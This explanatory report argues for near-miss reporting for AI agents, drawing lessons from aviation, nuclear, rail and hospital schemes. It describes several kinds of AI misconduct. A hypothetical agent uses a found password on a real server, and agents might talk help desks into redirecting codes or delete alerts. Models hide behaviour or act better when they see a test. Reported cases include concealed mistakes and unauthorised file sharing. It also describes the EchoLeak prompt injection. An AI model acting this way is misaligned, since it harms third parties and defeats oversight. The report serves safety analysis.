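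SAFE has no formal safe harbour. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but the companies most worried about lawsuits may have stayed away. A narrower legal protection might work better, covering the report and the employee who wrote it but leaving the company liable for any harm. A victim could still sue with evidence from server logs, but couldn't use the report's account of what the employee and her manager knew. The protection would apply only if the report was prompt and the company had preserved its records. Without the second condition, a company could keep fewer records so that a court would have less to find, as Wei and Heim warn.

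Such a promise would probably bring in more reports. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports, although people don't always do what they say they will in surveys. But the promise would also deprive some victims of the best evidence that a company had been negligent. Protection for outside researchers is much easier to justify, since they didn't create the flaws they report. Longpre and Appel propose that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules.

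The AI industry also has almost no unions. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes, including the Aviation Safety Action Program, in partnership with unions, which can negotiate the terms of a reporting scheme and support a member whose manager retaliates. AI companies could partly fill this role by letting staff elect one of the people who review reports, or by paying an outside body to receive them. Neither could put as much pressure as a union on a company that broke its promise.

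Flores also objects that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place without waiting for a report, whereas the public learned of the AI intrusions only when companies chose to disclose them. Immunity is worth less to a developer when a violation is less likely to be discovered. Suppose a violation would cost a developer $1 million if it were discovered. If the developer thinks there is a 2% chance of that, a promise of immunity is worth about $20,000, which may not cover the cost of investigating. At a 50% chance, it is worth $500,000.

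AI does have some outside observers, however. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI disclosed it. Flores describes how a cloud firewall caught an Alibaba agent called ROME while the team training it still assumed it was an ordinary security problem. Cloud providers and targets can't see everything an agent does, but they can detect its arrival. If they reported to the same body as the developers, a developer that kept quiet would be much more likely to be exposed. SAFE's draft invites cloud providers to take part, which may be one of its most useful features.

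### A first report that takes ten minutes

The first report should contain only what the receiving body needs in order to limit the damage and preserve the evidence. This form has seven fields, filled in for an invented near miss.

| Field | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | A test agent tried to log in to a supplier's server. It should have had no internet access. |
| When did it happen, and when did somebody notice? | 3 March, about 14:00 (estimated). An engineer noticed on 5 March. |
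| Which system was it? | Coding agent, version 4.2, internal test |
| Is it still going on, and who else could it affect? | We stopped the agent. We haven't told the supplier yet. |
| What prevented harm? | The server asked for a phone code. None of our own safeguards worked. |
| Which records exist, and are they safe? | The agent's log and permissions. We copied both on 5 March. |
| How can we reach you? | Through the anonymous message box |

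The form has separate fields for the date of the event and the date of its discovery because the gap between them measures how good the detection was. Sidhu and colleagues suggest letting reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, so that they don't delay the report to look up a date. For a near miss, the most important question is what prevented harm, because the answer shows whether the developer had any barrier left.

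The records need to be saved right away, because companies delete logs and engineers correct wrong settings. The reporter only has to confirm that somebody has saved them, since sending thousands of pages of prompts with the first report would delay it.

Other fields can wait:

- **The root cause.** The European Commission's draft template asks at first only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definitive cause to the final report.
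- **The number of people affected, and whether the harm is reversible.** Sidhu and colleagues note that reporters may not be able to assess these at first.
- **How often the failure recurs.** Longpre and Appel want this for flaws in a model's outputs, but somebody has to run the same prompts many times to find out.
- **The official category.** The receiving body can assign it, and will do so more consistently than hundreds of different reporters.
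- **The fix.** SAFE's 90 days would be a reasonable limit for an update, provided that the developer has already stopped the immediate danger.

The first form should accept "I don't know" as an answer to every question. An engineer who must name a cause on the first day will have to guess, and may spend the rest of the investigation defending the guess.

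## Turning reports into fixes and warnings

An engineer who reports that a test agent tried to log in to a supplier's server may know only that a phone code stopped it. Somebody still has to find out how the agent reached the internet and why it tried to log in, then fix the causes and warn others who could have the same problem.

### Saving the evidence

The work starts with triage, which means deciding how urgent each report is. The engineer has stopped the agent, but the supplier doesn't know that somebody else's software has its password, so the developer should call the supplier that day. Most reports are much less urgent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts reports from power plants with a fixed list of criteria, such as whether a safety system stopped working. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), this first sorting eliminated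 141 of that year's 165 reports and left 24 for closer analysis. AI developers have no standard classification of this kind, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so companies may disagree about how urgent the same kind of report is.

The developer also has to stop its systems from deleting the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A 30-day limit on the relevant logs would have erased the evidence of an OpenAI agent's access to the Australian health portal in June 2026, because OpenAI did not discover the access until August. The paper proposes that developers be allowed to delete complete logs after a default period unless an investigation needs them, but keep them longer where an agent can do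 more damage, such as by spending a user's money. Investigators also need records of the organisation's decisions, such as who approved a change to the agent's permissions.

They then try to reconstruct the event. To rerun the agent under the same conditions, they need the same model version and settings, and they may also need the model's harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding. A developer has all of this, but an outsider usually doesn't. Wei and Heim describe AI incident investigation as immature, although METR, a research organisation, has investigated the Hugging Face break-in. GovAI wants independent investigations of all sufficiently serious cases.

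A flaw called EchoLeak shows how little outsiders can establish without logs. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had misclassified them as a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Marking emails as untrusted might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

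### Working back from the harm

Suppose the investigators find that an engineer copied the test's permissions from an older test, and those permissions gave the agent internet access. The agent's task was to correct orders in a practice copy of the supplier's system, but the copy had crashed. The agent found the real password in a shared file and tried the real server.

One way to analyse this is with a fault tree, which starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The NRC's *Fault tree handbook* appeared in 1981 and became the leading technical guide to the method, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). Engineers can use fault trees to examine a design before anything goes wrong, and Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (1999) also lists accident investigation among their uses.

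For the example, the unwanted event is that the agent gets into the supplier's server. Four things must all happen:

- The agent can reach the internet, because **either** somebody set a permission wrongly **or** the network's own block failed.
- The agent has a working password, because **either** it found one in a file **or** it guessed one.
- The agent tries to log in.
- The phone code fails to stop it.

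An analyst would draw the four conditions under an AND gate and each pair of alternatives under an OR gate. The analyst would then list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the unwanted event. This tree has four such sets, because either way of reaching the internet can combine with either way of getting a password. In the near miss, everything in one of these sets happened except the failure of the phone code.

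Correcting the permission eliminates two of the four sets on the list, and removing the password from the shared file eliminates a third. That leaves the set in which the network's block fails and the agent guesses a password. A second, separate block that lets test machines contact only approved addresses would do more, because it would add another condition to every set.

### Asking why the agent tried

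The fault tree can include the event "the agent tries to log in" and give it a probability, much as it would for a valve that sticks, but it doesn't explain why the agent tries. Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to look for such explanations. It sorts causes into three groups and matches each with the records an investigator would need.

| Type of cause | What it covers | In the example | Useful records |
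|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, scaffolding | A standing instruction to finish every task without asking for help | The instructions, scaffolding logs, a log of changes to the system |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A crashed practice copy, internet access and a password in a shared file | The user's request, the files the agent read, tool versions and errors |
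| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent took the real server for a backup of the practice copy | The agent's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws that people can observe in an agent's behaviour or output, without assuming that the agent thinks like a human. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached a decision, so investigators should treat a sentence such as "this must be the backup" as a clue and test it, for example by labelling the real server clearly and running the agent again.

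The fault tree suggests stronger barriers, which can work whatever the agent's reasons are. The framework suggests labelling real systems and telling the agent to stop and ask when a practice system is down. Those changes could also prevent attempts where nobody has built a barrier, but only if the agent reads the label and follows the instruction. The developer should probably install the second network block first, because it can quickly check whether a block works.

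The right fix also depends on which cognitive error occurred. If the agent's reasoning had shown that it recognised the server as real and forbidden, a clearer label would not help. The developer might then want to change the model's training, but Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide undesirable behaviour. Training the agent not to write about break-ins could likewise deprive the developer of the evidence it would need to investigate the next one.

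### Checking that the fix works

Each fix, like each issue from a horizon scan, needs an owner and a deadline. Nuclear plant operators still find this difficult after decades of practice. The NRC reviewed inspection findings from 2015 to 2024 that had significantly raised the risk of an event, and the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting problems.

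The owner can check a fix by repeating the conditions of the near miss. Suppose the agent tried the real server in 6 of 100 reruns before the developer changed its instructions. Ten reruns without an attempt after the change would be weak evidence that the fix works, because even a useless fix would have a 54% chance of passing. The owner needs 49 reruns without an attempt to reduce that chance below 5%. The agent may also behave better if it recognises the rerun as a test, so the owner should keep watching for attempts in ordinary work.

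Other organisations can use the lesson only if somebody publishes it. NRC sends its finished analyses to the plants concerned and lists every precursor in a public database, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) similarly collects oil and gas companies' own accounts of events that could have been very serious. But that collection, which covers 2025, and NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) both appeared in June 2026. Warnings may be needed much sooner, since the 1974 crash at Dulles came only six weeks after the United near miss. A reporting scheme for AI therefore also needs short, immediate warnings, which could give the type of agent, the barrier that failed and a temporary precaution before anyone has established the cause.

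### Finding patterns in many reports

A single near miss may be bad luck, but ten with the same cause suggest a problem that one fix could solve. Analysts have to be careful about what counts as the same cause. Ezell and colleagues discuss two accidents in which the same self-driving vehicle did similar harm. The vehicle misread a stop sign in one and failed to deal with unexpected braking in the other. A broad classification could label both "vehicle collision" and assign them the same technical cause, which would hide the difference an engineer needs to know about.

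The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes. Some group incidents by cause and others by harm, but none covers the whole database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. One scheme lets editors mark a cause as "known" or "potential", which is useful when most of the evidence comes from the press.

Before counting incidents, editors also have to work out which reports describe the same event. They do this by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could help, using 3,805 reports about 815 incidents from the database. The best model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks every incident by its similarity to a new report.

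| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
| Best model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

Russo and colleagues also tested the model by training it on reports in date order, in five batches. Its score fell to 88.3% after the third batch but reached 95.3% after the last, so more data didn't always help. They hadn't yet tried the system in the editors' daily work.

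These are good results for a tedious job, but matching reports of one event is much easier than recognising a shared cause. For example, the database has two articles that obviously describe the same accident, in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, although one headline mentions 24 workers and the other 54. Two developers' reports about different agents, servers and passwords might have little wording in common even if both agents had mistaken a real system for a practice copy. The software also produces a ranking for every report, so an editor still has to notice the reports that match no earlier incident, which are the ones horizon scanners most want to see.

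### What a count of reports can't show

Suppose one company reports 60 near misses in a quarter and another reports 20. If the first ran its agents two million times and the second 100,000 times, the first reported 30 near misses per million runs and the second reported 200. Even these figures aren't true rates of near misses, because the companies may notice and report different shares of them. If the first company adds an easy way to report, its count could double without any change in how its agents behave.

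A count also gives trivial and serious events the same weight. The NRC identified 74 precursors, events that could have led to reactor core damage, in the ten years to 2024. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, averaging about 67 times as much risk each as the other 72. A regulator that only watched the total could mistake a fall from 74 to 60 for progress while the most dangerous kind of event became more common.

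Grouping events can reveal changes that don't show in the total. The NRC found no significant trend in the total number of precursors over the decade, but 16 precursors in the last three years of that decade involved failures of emergency diesel generators, matching the highest number for any three-year period in the programme's history. These precursors also showed no statistically significant trend over the decade, so the recent number is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that generators are getting worse.

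### How close was it to harm?

Precursor analysis estimates how likely a near miss was to end in harm. An independent committee recommended in 1978 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse near misses. The NRC set up its programme only in the summer of 1979, shortly after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

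NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Analysts take a risk model of the plant, mark the equipment that failed as failed, and give everything else its usual chance of failing. They then calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged. If nothing set off an emergency, they calculate how much the probability of damage rose while the equipment was out of order. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. Results of one in a thousand or more count as significant, and NRC reports them to Congress. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant had a damaged reactor vessel head and possible faults in its emergency cooling, and the combined result was six in a thousand.

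Analysts also look for faults that overlap in time. If one of a plant's two generators fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since it last passed. If the other generator was out for maintenance for five days in that period, the danger was greatest on those days. AI developers could make the same check. A wrong permission that lasted a month matters much more if the monitor that should catch its effects was switched off for part of that time.

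Now suppose that 60 times in a quarter, an agent reaches an outside server with a working password and only a phone code stands in its way. If phone codes fail once in 50 such attempts, the expected number of harm events is:

60 × 1/50 = 1.2

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harm event in the quarter is 1 − (49/50)⁶⁰, or about 70%. A quarter in which all 60 attempts fail is therefore partly luck, and the developer shouldn't wait for a break-in before acting.

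Nobody may know how often phone codes fail against agents. If the only evidence is 60 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly one in 20. A barrier with a failure rate of p stops 60 independent attempts with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 4.9%, the 95% upper bound. At that rate, the developer should expect about three harm events in the next 60 attempts. Showing that the code fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 60 attempts a quarter, that would take more than 12 years, so it would be better to test the barrier deliberately.

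An organisation may not welcome these numbers. NASA once calculated a probability of mission success that it considered unacceptably low, and according to its handbook, this discouraged it from doing more quantitative risk analysis until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. A developer that calculated a 70% chance of a break-in each quarter might also be tempted to avoid further analysis.

### When barriers fail together

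The 70% and the upper bound both assume that the attempts are independent, which wouldn't be true if the servers shared a flaw. Suppose all the servers use the same phone-code software. In one quarter out of 50, on average, a bug lets every agent through, and in the other 49 the software stops them all. The expected number of harm events is still 1.2 a quarter, but the chance of any harm in a given quarter is now 2% instead of 70%, and when harm comes there are 60 break-ins at once. The 60 clean attempts would then amount to a single trial and be nearly worthless as evidence, because the upper bound on the chance of a bad quarter would be 95%.

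Shared flaws also make several barriers look safer than they are. Suppose the supplier's security staff would miss one intrusion in 20. If their mistakes are independent of failures of the phone code, the chance that both barriers fail is 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. But if the codes and security alerts both go to an inbox the agent can read and edit, an agent that gets the code can also delete the alert. The chance of both failing could then be close to one in 50, 20 times as high.

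An adaptive agent is harder to allow for than a worn pump because it can read an error message and try something else, so its past failures may not predict its next attempt. If on its 61st attempt it persuades the supplier's help desk to send the code to another number, the old failure rate of one in 50 no longer applies. Other agents could use the same method if they share notes, or think of it themselves if they run on the same model. Analysts should therefore count the different methods the agents tried as well as the number of attempts, because they learn very little about the help desk from 60 attempts with the same stolen password.

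Precursor analysis will be less exact for AI than for reactors. The NRC has a detailed model of each plant, and its 2024 review found no new ways for components to fail. AI developers have no equivalent model for agents, and they most need to discover new kinds of failure. The calculations can still help developers decide which near misses to investigate first, provided that they also repeat the calculations with a much higher failure rate.

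### What the next scan should look for

Horizon scanners can use the results to decide what to look for. If phone codes prevented harm in all 60 near misses, the scanners should look for anything that could defeat phone codes, even if no agent has done it yet. They might find a forum post about fraudsters who use artificial voices to persuade help desks to change a customer's number. Reports that fit no existing group are also worth reading, because they may be the first signs of a new kind of failure.

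Analysts can then use the scan's findings to revise the reporting scheme's follow-up form. After finding the forum post, they could add the question "Did the agent contact a person to get past a check?" If the answer is yes in three reports in the next quarter, analysts know that the old failure rate is probably too low. Without the question, they might have recorded all three as ordinary failed logins. If the answer is never yes, they should check whether developers keep records of agents' calls and messages before concluding that the problem is rare.

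Near misses can also show earlier whether a scan was right. The AI Incident Database keeps a separate category, "issues", for alleged harms that nobody has yet observed. If scanners list the help-desk trick in January and the first near miss of that kind arrives in June, reviewers can credit them with at least five months' warning without waiting for a successful attack.

Each new question takes reporters' time, so it should have an end date. If two quarters of reports from developers with adequate records contain no sign of the problem, the scheme can replace the question with one about something the latest scan found.

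## Whether near-miss reporting has reduced harm in other industries

Collecting reports, finding causes and testing fixes takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if less harm happens as a result. Other industries have done this work for decades and should be able to say whether it pays off. Their evidence is easy to misread, though, because people often run together four different outcomes:

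- **Reports received.** People know about the scheme and trust it enough to use it.
- **Lessons found.** The reports reveal a hazard or a cause that the organisation didn't know about.
- **Practices changed.** Somebody repairs the equipment, rewrites the rule or retrains the staff.
- **Harm reduced.** There are fewer deaths, injuries or losses than there would have been without the scheme.

A scheme can achieve any of these without achieving the next. United Airlines had achieved the first two before the Dulles crash, but another airline's plane still crashed.

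### Aviation has no comparison group

The US aviation scheme has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with regular warnings about hazards and with information that no other source provides. Some other aviation reporting is close to complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. But even complete reporting can prevent collisions only if airports use the reports.

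Measuring how many accidents the scheme has prevented is much harder. It has covered the whole country since 1976, so there are no similar American airlines without it to compare against. Much else changed in the same period. For example, airliners got equipment that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground, which addresses the kind of crash that led to the scheme. The accident record can't show how much of the later improvement came from pilots' reports rather than from these other changes.

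Individual corrections are easier to attribute to reports. If a pilot reports a confusing chart and the publisher redraws it after a warning from NASA, the report probably caused the correction. With so many reports, it would be surprising if none of these corrections had prevented an accident. But nobody knows how many of the hazards would have been found without the reports, or how many would have hurt someone if they had not been found.

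### Four railway trials

Railways provide better evidence because the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) first tried the aviation model at a few sites. Its Confidential Close Call Reporting System keeps the neutral recipient and the protection from discipline. It also adds a local team of workers, managers and an FRA inspector to look for causes and recommend fixes.

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the scheme for five years at each of four sites, two freight and two passenger. It used interviews, surveys and the companies' own accident records. At two sites, it could also compare derailments with those in parts of the same company without the scheme.

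| Site | What the evaluators counted | Before | After | Change | Change without the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison |
| 3 | Yard derailments, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) | No comparison |
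| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

For Site 2, the "before" figure also includes seven months of the trial in which nobody reported a damaged switch.

The evaluation's main finding is that derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three sites. Site 1 provides the best evidence, since derailments there fell sharply while those at a similar site nearby did not. But Site 1 had more room to improve because its derailment rate began at more than twice the comparison site's, and its rate was still slightly higher afterwards. It also had another safety programme for at least part of the trial.

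Derailments fell by 32% at Site 4, but they fell by 40% in the rest of the company, so the before-and-after figure alone is misleading. No comparison is available for Sites 2 and 3, so a wider decline could also explain their results.

Site 2's result also depends on an adjustment for snow, which was unusually heavy during the trial. After the adjustment, the fall in derailments is statistically significant, and Ranney and colleagues estimate that it would have been close to 50% in equal weather. But their model assumes that derailments rise in direct proportion to each month's snowfall, which is implausible for months without snow. Without the adjustment, the published rates imply that derailments fell from about 43 in 54 months to about 25 in 45. By a rough calculation, a difference that big would occur by chance about one time in six. Snow still needs to be accounted for, so the effect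 may be real, but it is less certain than the published result suggests.

### Why derailments might have fallen

The most convincing evidence from Site 2 is the way the scheme seems to have reduced derailments. When a train passes through a wrongly set switch, it can damage the switch and leave it dangerous for the next train. Crews used to try to repair the damage themselves, sometimes badly, because a manager who heard about it might discipline them. Under the scheme they could call a manager, who sent someone qualified. Derailments went back up in the months when nobody reported damaged switches.

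The railway already knew that damaged switches derail trains, so clever analysis of causes was unnecessary. Staff had been hiding the damage to avoid punishment, and much of the benefit probably came from removing that punishment so that they would stop.

The number of known problems rose as a result. At Site 1, recorded incidents, mostly damaged switches, rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month, while derailments fell during the trial. At Site 2, the increase gave some people a bad impression of the scheme, and its supporters had to explain that the damage wasn't new.

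Injuries at Site 2 also fell, from 9.29 to 7.60 a month, while the local team was making fixes that might prevent them. Injuries returned to about their old level when many team members left at once and their replacements had to learn the job. This pattern is consistent with a real effect, but team members helped decide which fixes counted, so the periods being compared weren't set in advance.

Some of the other improvements are weak evidence of greater safety. Site 3 held 39% fewer disciplinary hearings, which saved an estimated $890,000, but a scheme that promises not to discipline people will reduce hearings even if it prevents no accidents. Ranney and colleagues rejected one possible measure of speeding for the same reason and found no better one, so they couldn't tell whether the scheme reduced speeding, the most common subject of the reports.

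The evaluators may also have improved the results by regularly telling the sites how their fixes were working, which the sites had trouble tracking on their own. A railway that adopts the scheme without five years of visits from researchers may do worse. The FRA, which created the scheme, also sponsored the evaluation and used the findings to recruit more companies.

### Many notices and few new machines

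Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) later evaluated how the scheme worked as more railways joined. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, they classified 232 fixes that railways made or proposed under the scheme.

| Type of fix | Share |
|---|---|
| Administrative, such as a changed procedure | 43.5% |
| Symbolic, such as a sign | 27.2% |
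| Engineering, such as modified equipment | 15.5% |
| Behavioural | 13.8% |

The most common fix was a written notice. Notices are quick and cheap, but they only help people who read and remember them, whereas a redesigned switch also protects someone who is tired. One of the more inventive fixes was a training course in which employees act out events from the reports and experienced colleagues comment on what they do. Other railways have since adopted the course.

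The scheme has changed practices, but it is unclear how much harm this has prevented. Most railways didn't formally track whether their fixes worked. Multer and colleagues found that participating railways only sometimes had lower accident rates than others, and the comparison couldn't account for other differences between them. Railways that volunteered may well have been more careful to begin with.

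The number of reports cannot replace these missing figures. It fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020 because the pandemic cut rail services and staff, so the drop is not evidence that work became safer.

Only 23 of nearly 800 American railways were taking part in the Close Call System in August 2022, though they employed about 23% of eligible workers, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). Kelley (2025) gives a newer count of 24, including Amtrak, and reports that no large freight railway has ever continued beyond a trial.

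In March 2023, after a derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, released toxic gases, the large freight companies all promised to join the scheme. Only two, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, started trials. CBS News reports that companies called the scheme cumbersome and no better than their own internal processes. They could be right that it is no better, because neither federal evaluation compared it with those processes. CBS News also reports that studies show a fall in accidents of about 20%, but this overstates the evidence. In the four trials, 20% was the fall in derailments at Site 3, and it wasn't statistically significant.

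The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), the newest federal study, doesn't show whether near-miss reporting reduces harm either, because it looks at how the trial ran rather than at accidents. It covers three terminals of one large freight railway. Workers were wary of the promises of confidentiality and protection, and their reports often lacked the detail needed to find a cause.

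One team in that trial found that its terminal was using outdated terminology and corrected it. When the researchers asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not suggested a wider correction. The lesson therefore stayed at that terminal, much as United's lesson stayed within the airline in 1974.

### Hospitals have plenty of reports

Health care has had longer to learn from reports, but the results have been disappointing. In *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?*, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed studies that compared reporting with other ways of finding hazards, and studies of whether hospitals learned from reports. They found little evidence that reporting identified hazards better than other methods did. They concluded that reporting had improved some processes of care, but found little evidence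 that it reduced harm to patients.

Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in 2016 that health care had drawn the wrong lesson from aviation and focused on collecting large numbers of reports instead of investigating them and acting on the findings. Site 4 of the railway trials fits this explanation. It received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but the scheme had no measurable effect on its derailments.

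Receiving more reports than a hospital can act on can eventually lead staff to report too little. Health Quality Ontario lists inadequate feedback and the belief that reporting doesn't improve safety among the reasons health workers give for not reporting. A nurse whose report led to no action has good reason to believe this the next time.

An effect on rare harm is very hard to detect, so the lack of evidence on patients doesn't prove that reporting is useless. Suppose a hospital has ten serious injuries a year from errors, and a reporting scheme prevents two of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this excellent result by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 35 years of records from before the scheme and 35 from after it. They could instead study 35 such hospitals for a year before and a year after, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Small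 studies would therefore probably find no effect even if reporting works.

### A law that may work by frightening companies

The clearest figure for reduced harm comes from a different sort of scheme, the state laws that make US companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Kesari's study of these laws found the 10.1% fall in identity-theft complaints that Wei and Heim cite.

This is better evidence on harm than aviation offers, since states without the requirement can serve as a comparison. It is still indirect, because complaints aren't the same as thefts, and a victim might complain to a different office once the state gets involved.

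The study also isn't evidence for near-miss reporting, because the laws cover thefts that have already happened and the reports go to an official who can take a company to court. A company could protect its data better just to avoid having to file a report, without learning anything from other companies' breaches, and this kind of deterrence doesn't require analysts, bulletins or trust.

Reporting rules need to define carefully what must be reported. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that products become safer when the public can report problems to regulators, especially if the regulators can act against the manufacturer.

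Supporters of a voluntary, confidential exchange for near misses therefore shouldn't cite the 10.1% as evidence for it, because that result came from the fear of prosecution, which the exchange is meant to remove.

### Do small events and disasters have the same causes?

The theory behind near-miss reporting dates from 1931, when H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers inferred that reducing the number of no-injury accidents would reduce major injuries in proportion.

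Critics have objected that nobody can now check the records behind Heinrich's ratio, and that the ratio varies between settings. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, harmless incidents outnumbered those with minor harm by less than five to one, compared with more than ten to one in Heinrich's figures.

Even an accurate ratio wouldn't justify the inference, because it may combine unrelated events. Suppose that in a year a factory has 1,000 harmless slips and 20 harmless gas leaks, and that slips and leaks each cause one serious injury. Halving the slips would cut near misses by 49% and expected serious injuries by 25%. Halving the leaks would cut expected serious injuries by the same amount, but near misses by only 1%. A manager whose bonus depends on the total number of near misses will therefore work on the slips.

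The railway trials support a narrower version of the theory. A damaged switch is worth reporting because it can directly cause a derailment. At the two sites where derailments fell most, about a third of the reports the teams analysed were about derailments or switches. Few reports at any site dealt with injuries, and injuries fell at only one of the four sites. They didn't improve at two others, and the fourth didn't provide injury data.

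The work on derailments did not reduce injuries as well, which it should have done if accidents mostly came from general carelessness. Reporting a near miss seems to help prevent the particular accidents it could have turned into. Someone designing a scheme should therefore start from the worst accidents and ask what their near misses would look like, rather than collect whichever near misses are most common.

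### How a near miss can encourage risk

People can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses, treating good luck as a sign that the danger is smaller. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who knew about a near miss took more risk than people who didn't. In one experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on through dangerous weather. Those who had learned that earlier drives in such weather ended without damage were more willing to continue, although the stated odds of failure were the same.

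A participant in an experiment has less to lose than a railway manager, so the effect may be weaker in real organisations. But the experiment still gives a reason to doubt that reports are harmless when nobody acts on them. A bulletin reporting that a train stopped in time and nobody was hurt could make its readers slightly more willing to take risks.

The way a report describes a near miss probably affects how people respond. In later work, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that people became more cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it looked like one they had escaped. To encourage caution, a rail bulletin could say how far a train was from the one ahead and how long it would have taken to stop on a wet day. The nuclear industry's estimates of how close an event came to damaging a reactor serve the same purpose by quantifying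 the role of luck.

### Where the schemes did better

Ranney and colleagues rated how well each railway site ran the scheme, and the three sites where derailments fell had the best ratings. The differences between the sites are specific enough to be useful, but four sites are too few to show which parts of the scheme mattered, and the same evaluators gave the ratings and measured the results.

The successful sites got more useful information from fewer reports. At Site 4, some workers seemed more interested in protection from discipline than in explaining what had happened, so their reports lacked detail. NASA phones workers to fill in such gaps, but only about 50% to 60% respond, according to Multer and colleagues. One likely reason is that the call comes from an unknown number. Multer and colleagues suggest letting workers say on the form how they want NASA to contact them, which would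 cost almost nothing.

Workers at the successful sites also helped carry out the fixes, and each site had a champion with influence throughout the company. At Site 4, workers left the fixes to management. Disputes over who deserved protection damaged trust further, as did disciplining some of the workers who had reported. The share of workers willing to report fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83% at Sites 1 and 2. Of the unwilling workers at Site 4, 55% said reporting was too much bother, 29% feared punishment and 23% expected nothing to change.

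However, attitudes can improve without any effect on accidents. Workers at all four sites, including Site 4, came to think better of their supervisors, so a company that judged its scheme by a staff survey alone could easily have called Site 4 a success.

At Site 2, both derailments and injuries went back up when the scheme lapsed, so a company has to keep the scheme running to keep the benefits. Site 1 later withdrew even though it had the best figures of the four sites, partly because it feared that a national database would reveal whose reports they were.

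Metro-North, a railway in the New York area, has dealt with several of these problems by assigning a full-time manager to support the scheme. The manager trains the local team, analyses trends in its reports and helps it work with senior managers, but lets the team make its own decisions. Metro-North also records its fixes and tracks what happens after them, so it has a better chance than most of finding out whether they prevent accidents.

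## What the AI record shows so far

Nobody can yet compare AI incidents before and after the adoption of near-miss reporting, as the railway evaluators could with derailments, because AI had no widely adopted near-miss system when Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2026. The evidence is therefore indirect. Public collections show which AI failures reach the news, and a US order on automated vehicles shows what companies report when they have to. The agent incidents of 2026 show how long a failure can stay hidden when no reporting scheme covers it.

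### New channels since July

On 16 September, OpenAI began publishing reports on its models' unauthorised behaviour. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, an incident can qualify even if it harmed no one, and none of the first six had significant consequences. In one case from May, a model posted its own document online and then cited it as a source. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* mentions other cases in which models concealed mistakes or agents shared files without permission.

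Other developers could learn from such cases, much as pilots learn from one another's reports. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. The six cases could have come from a thousand runs or a billion, and OpenAI warns that they don't show how often its models behave this way.

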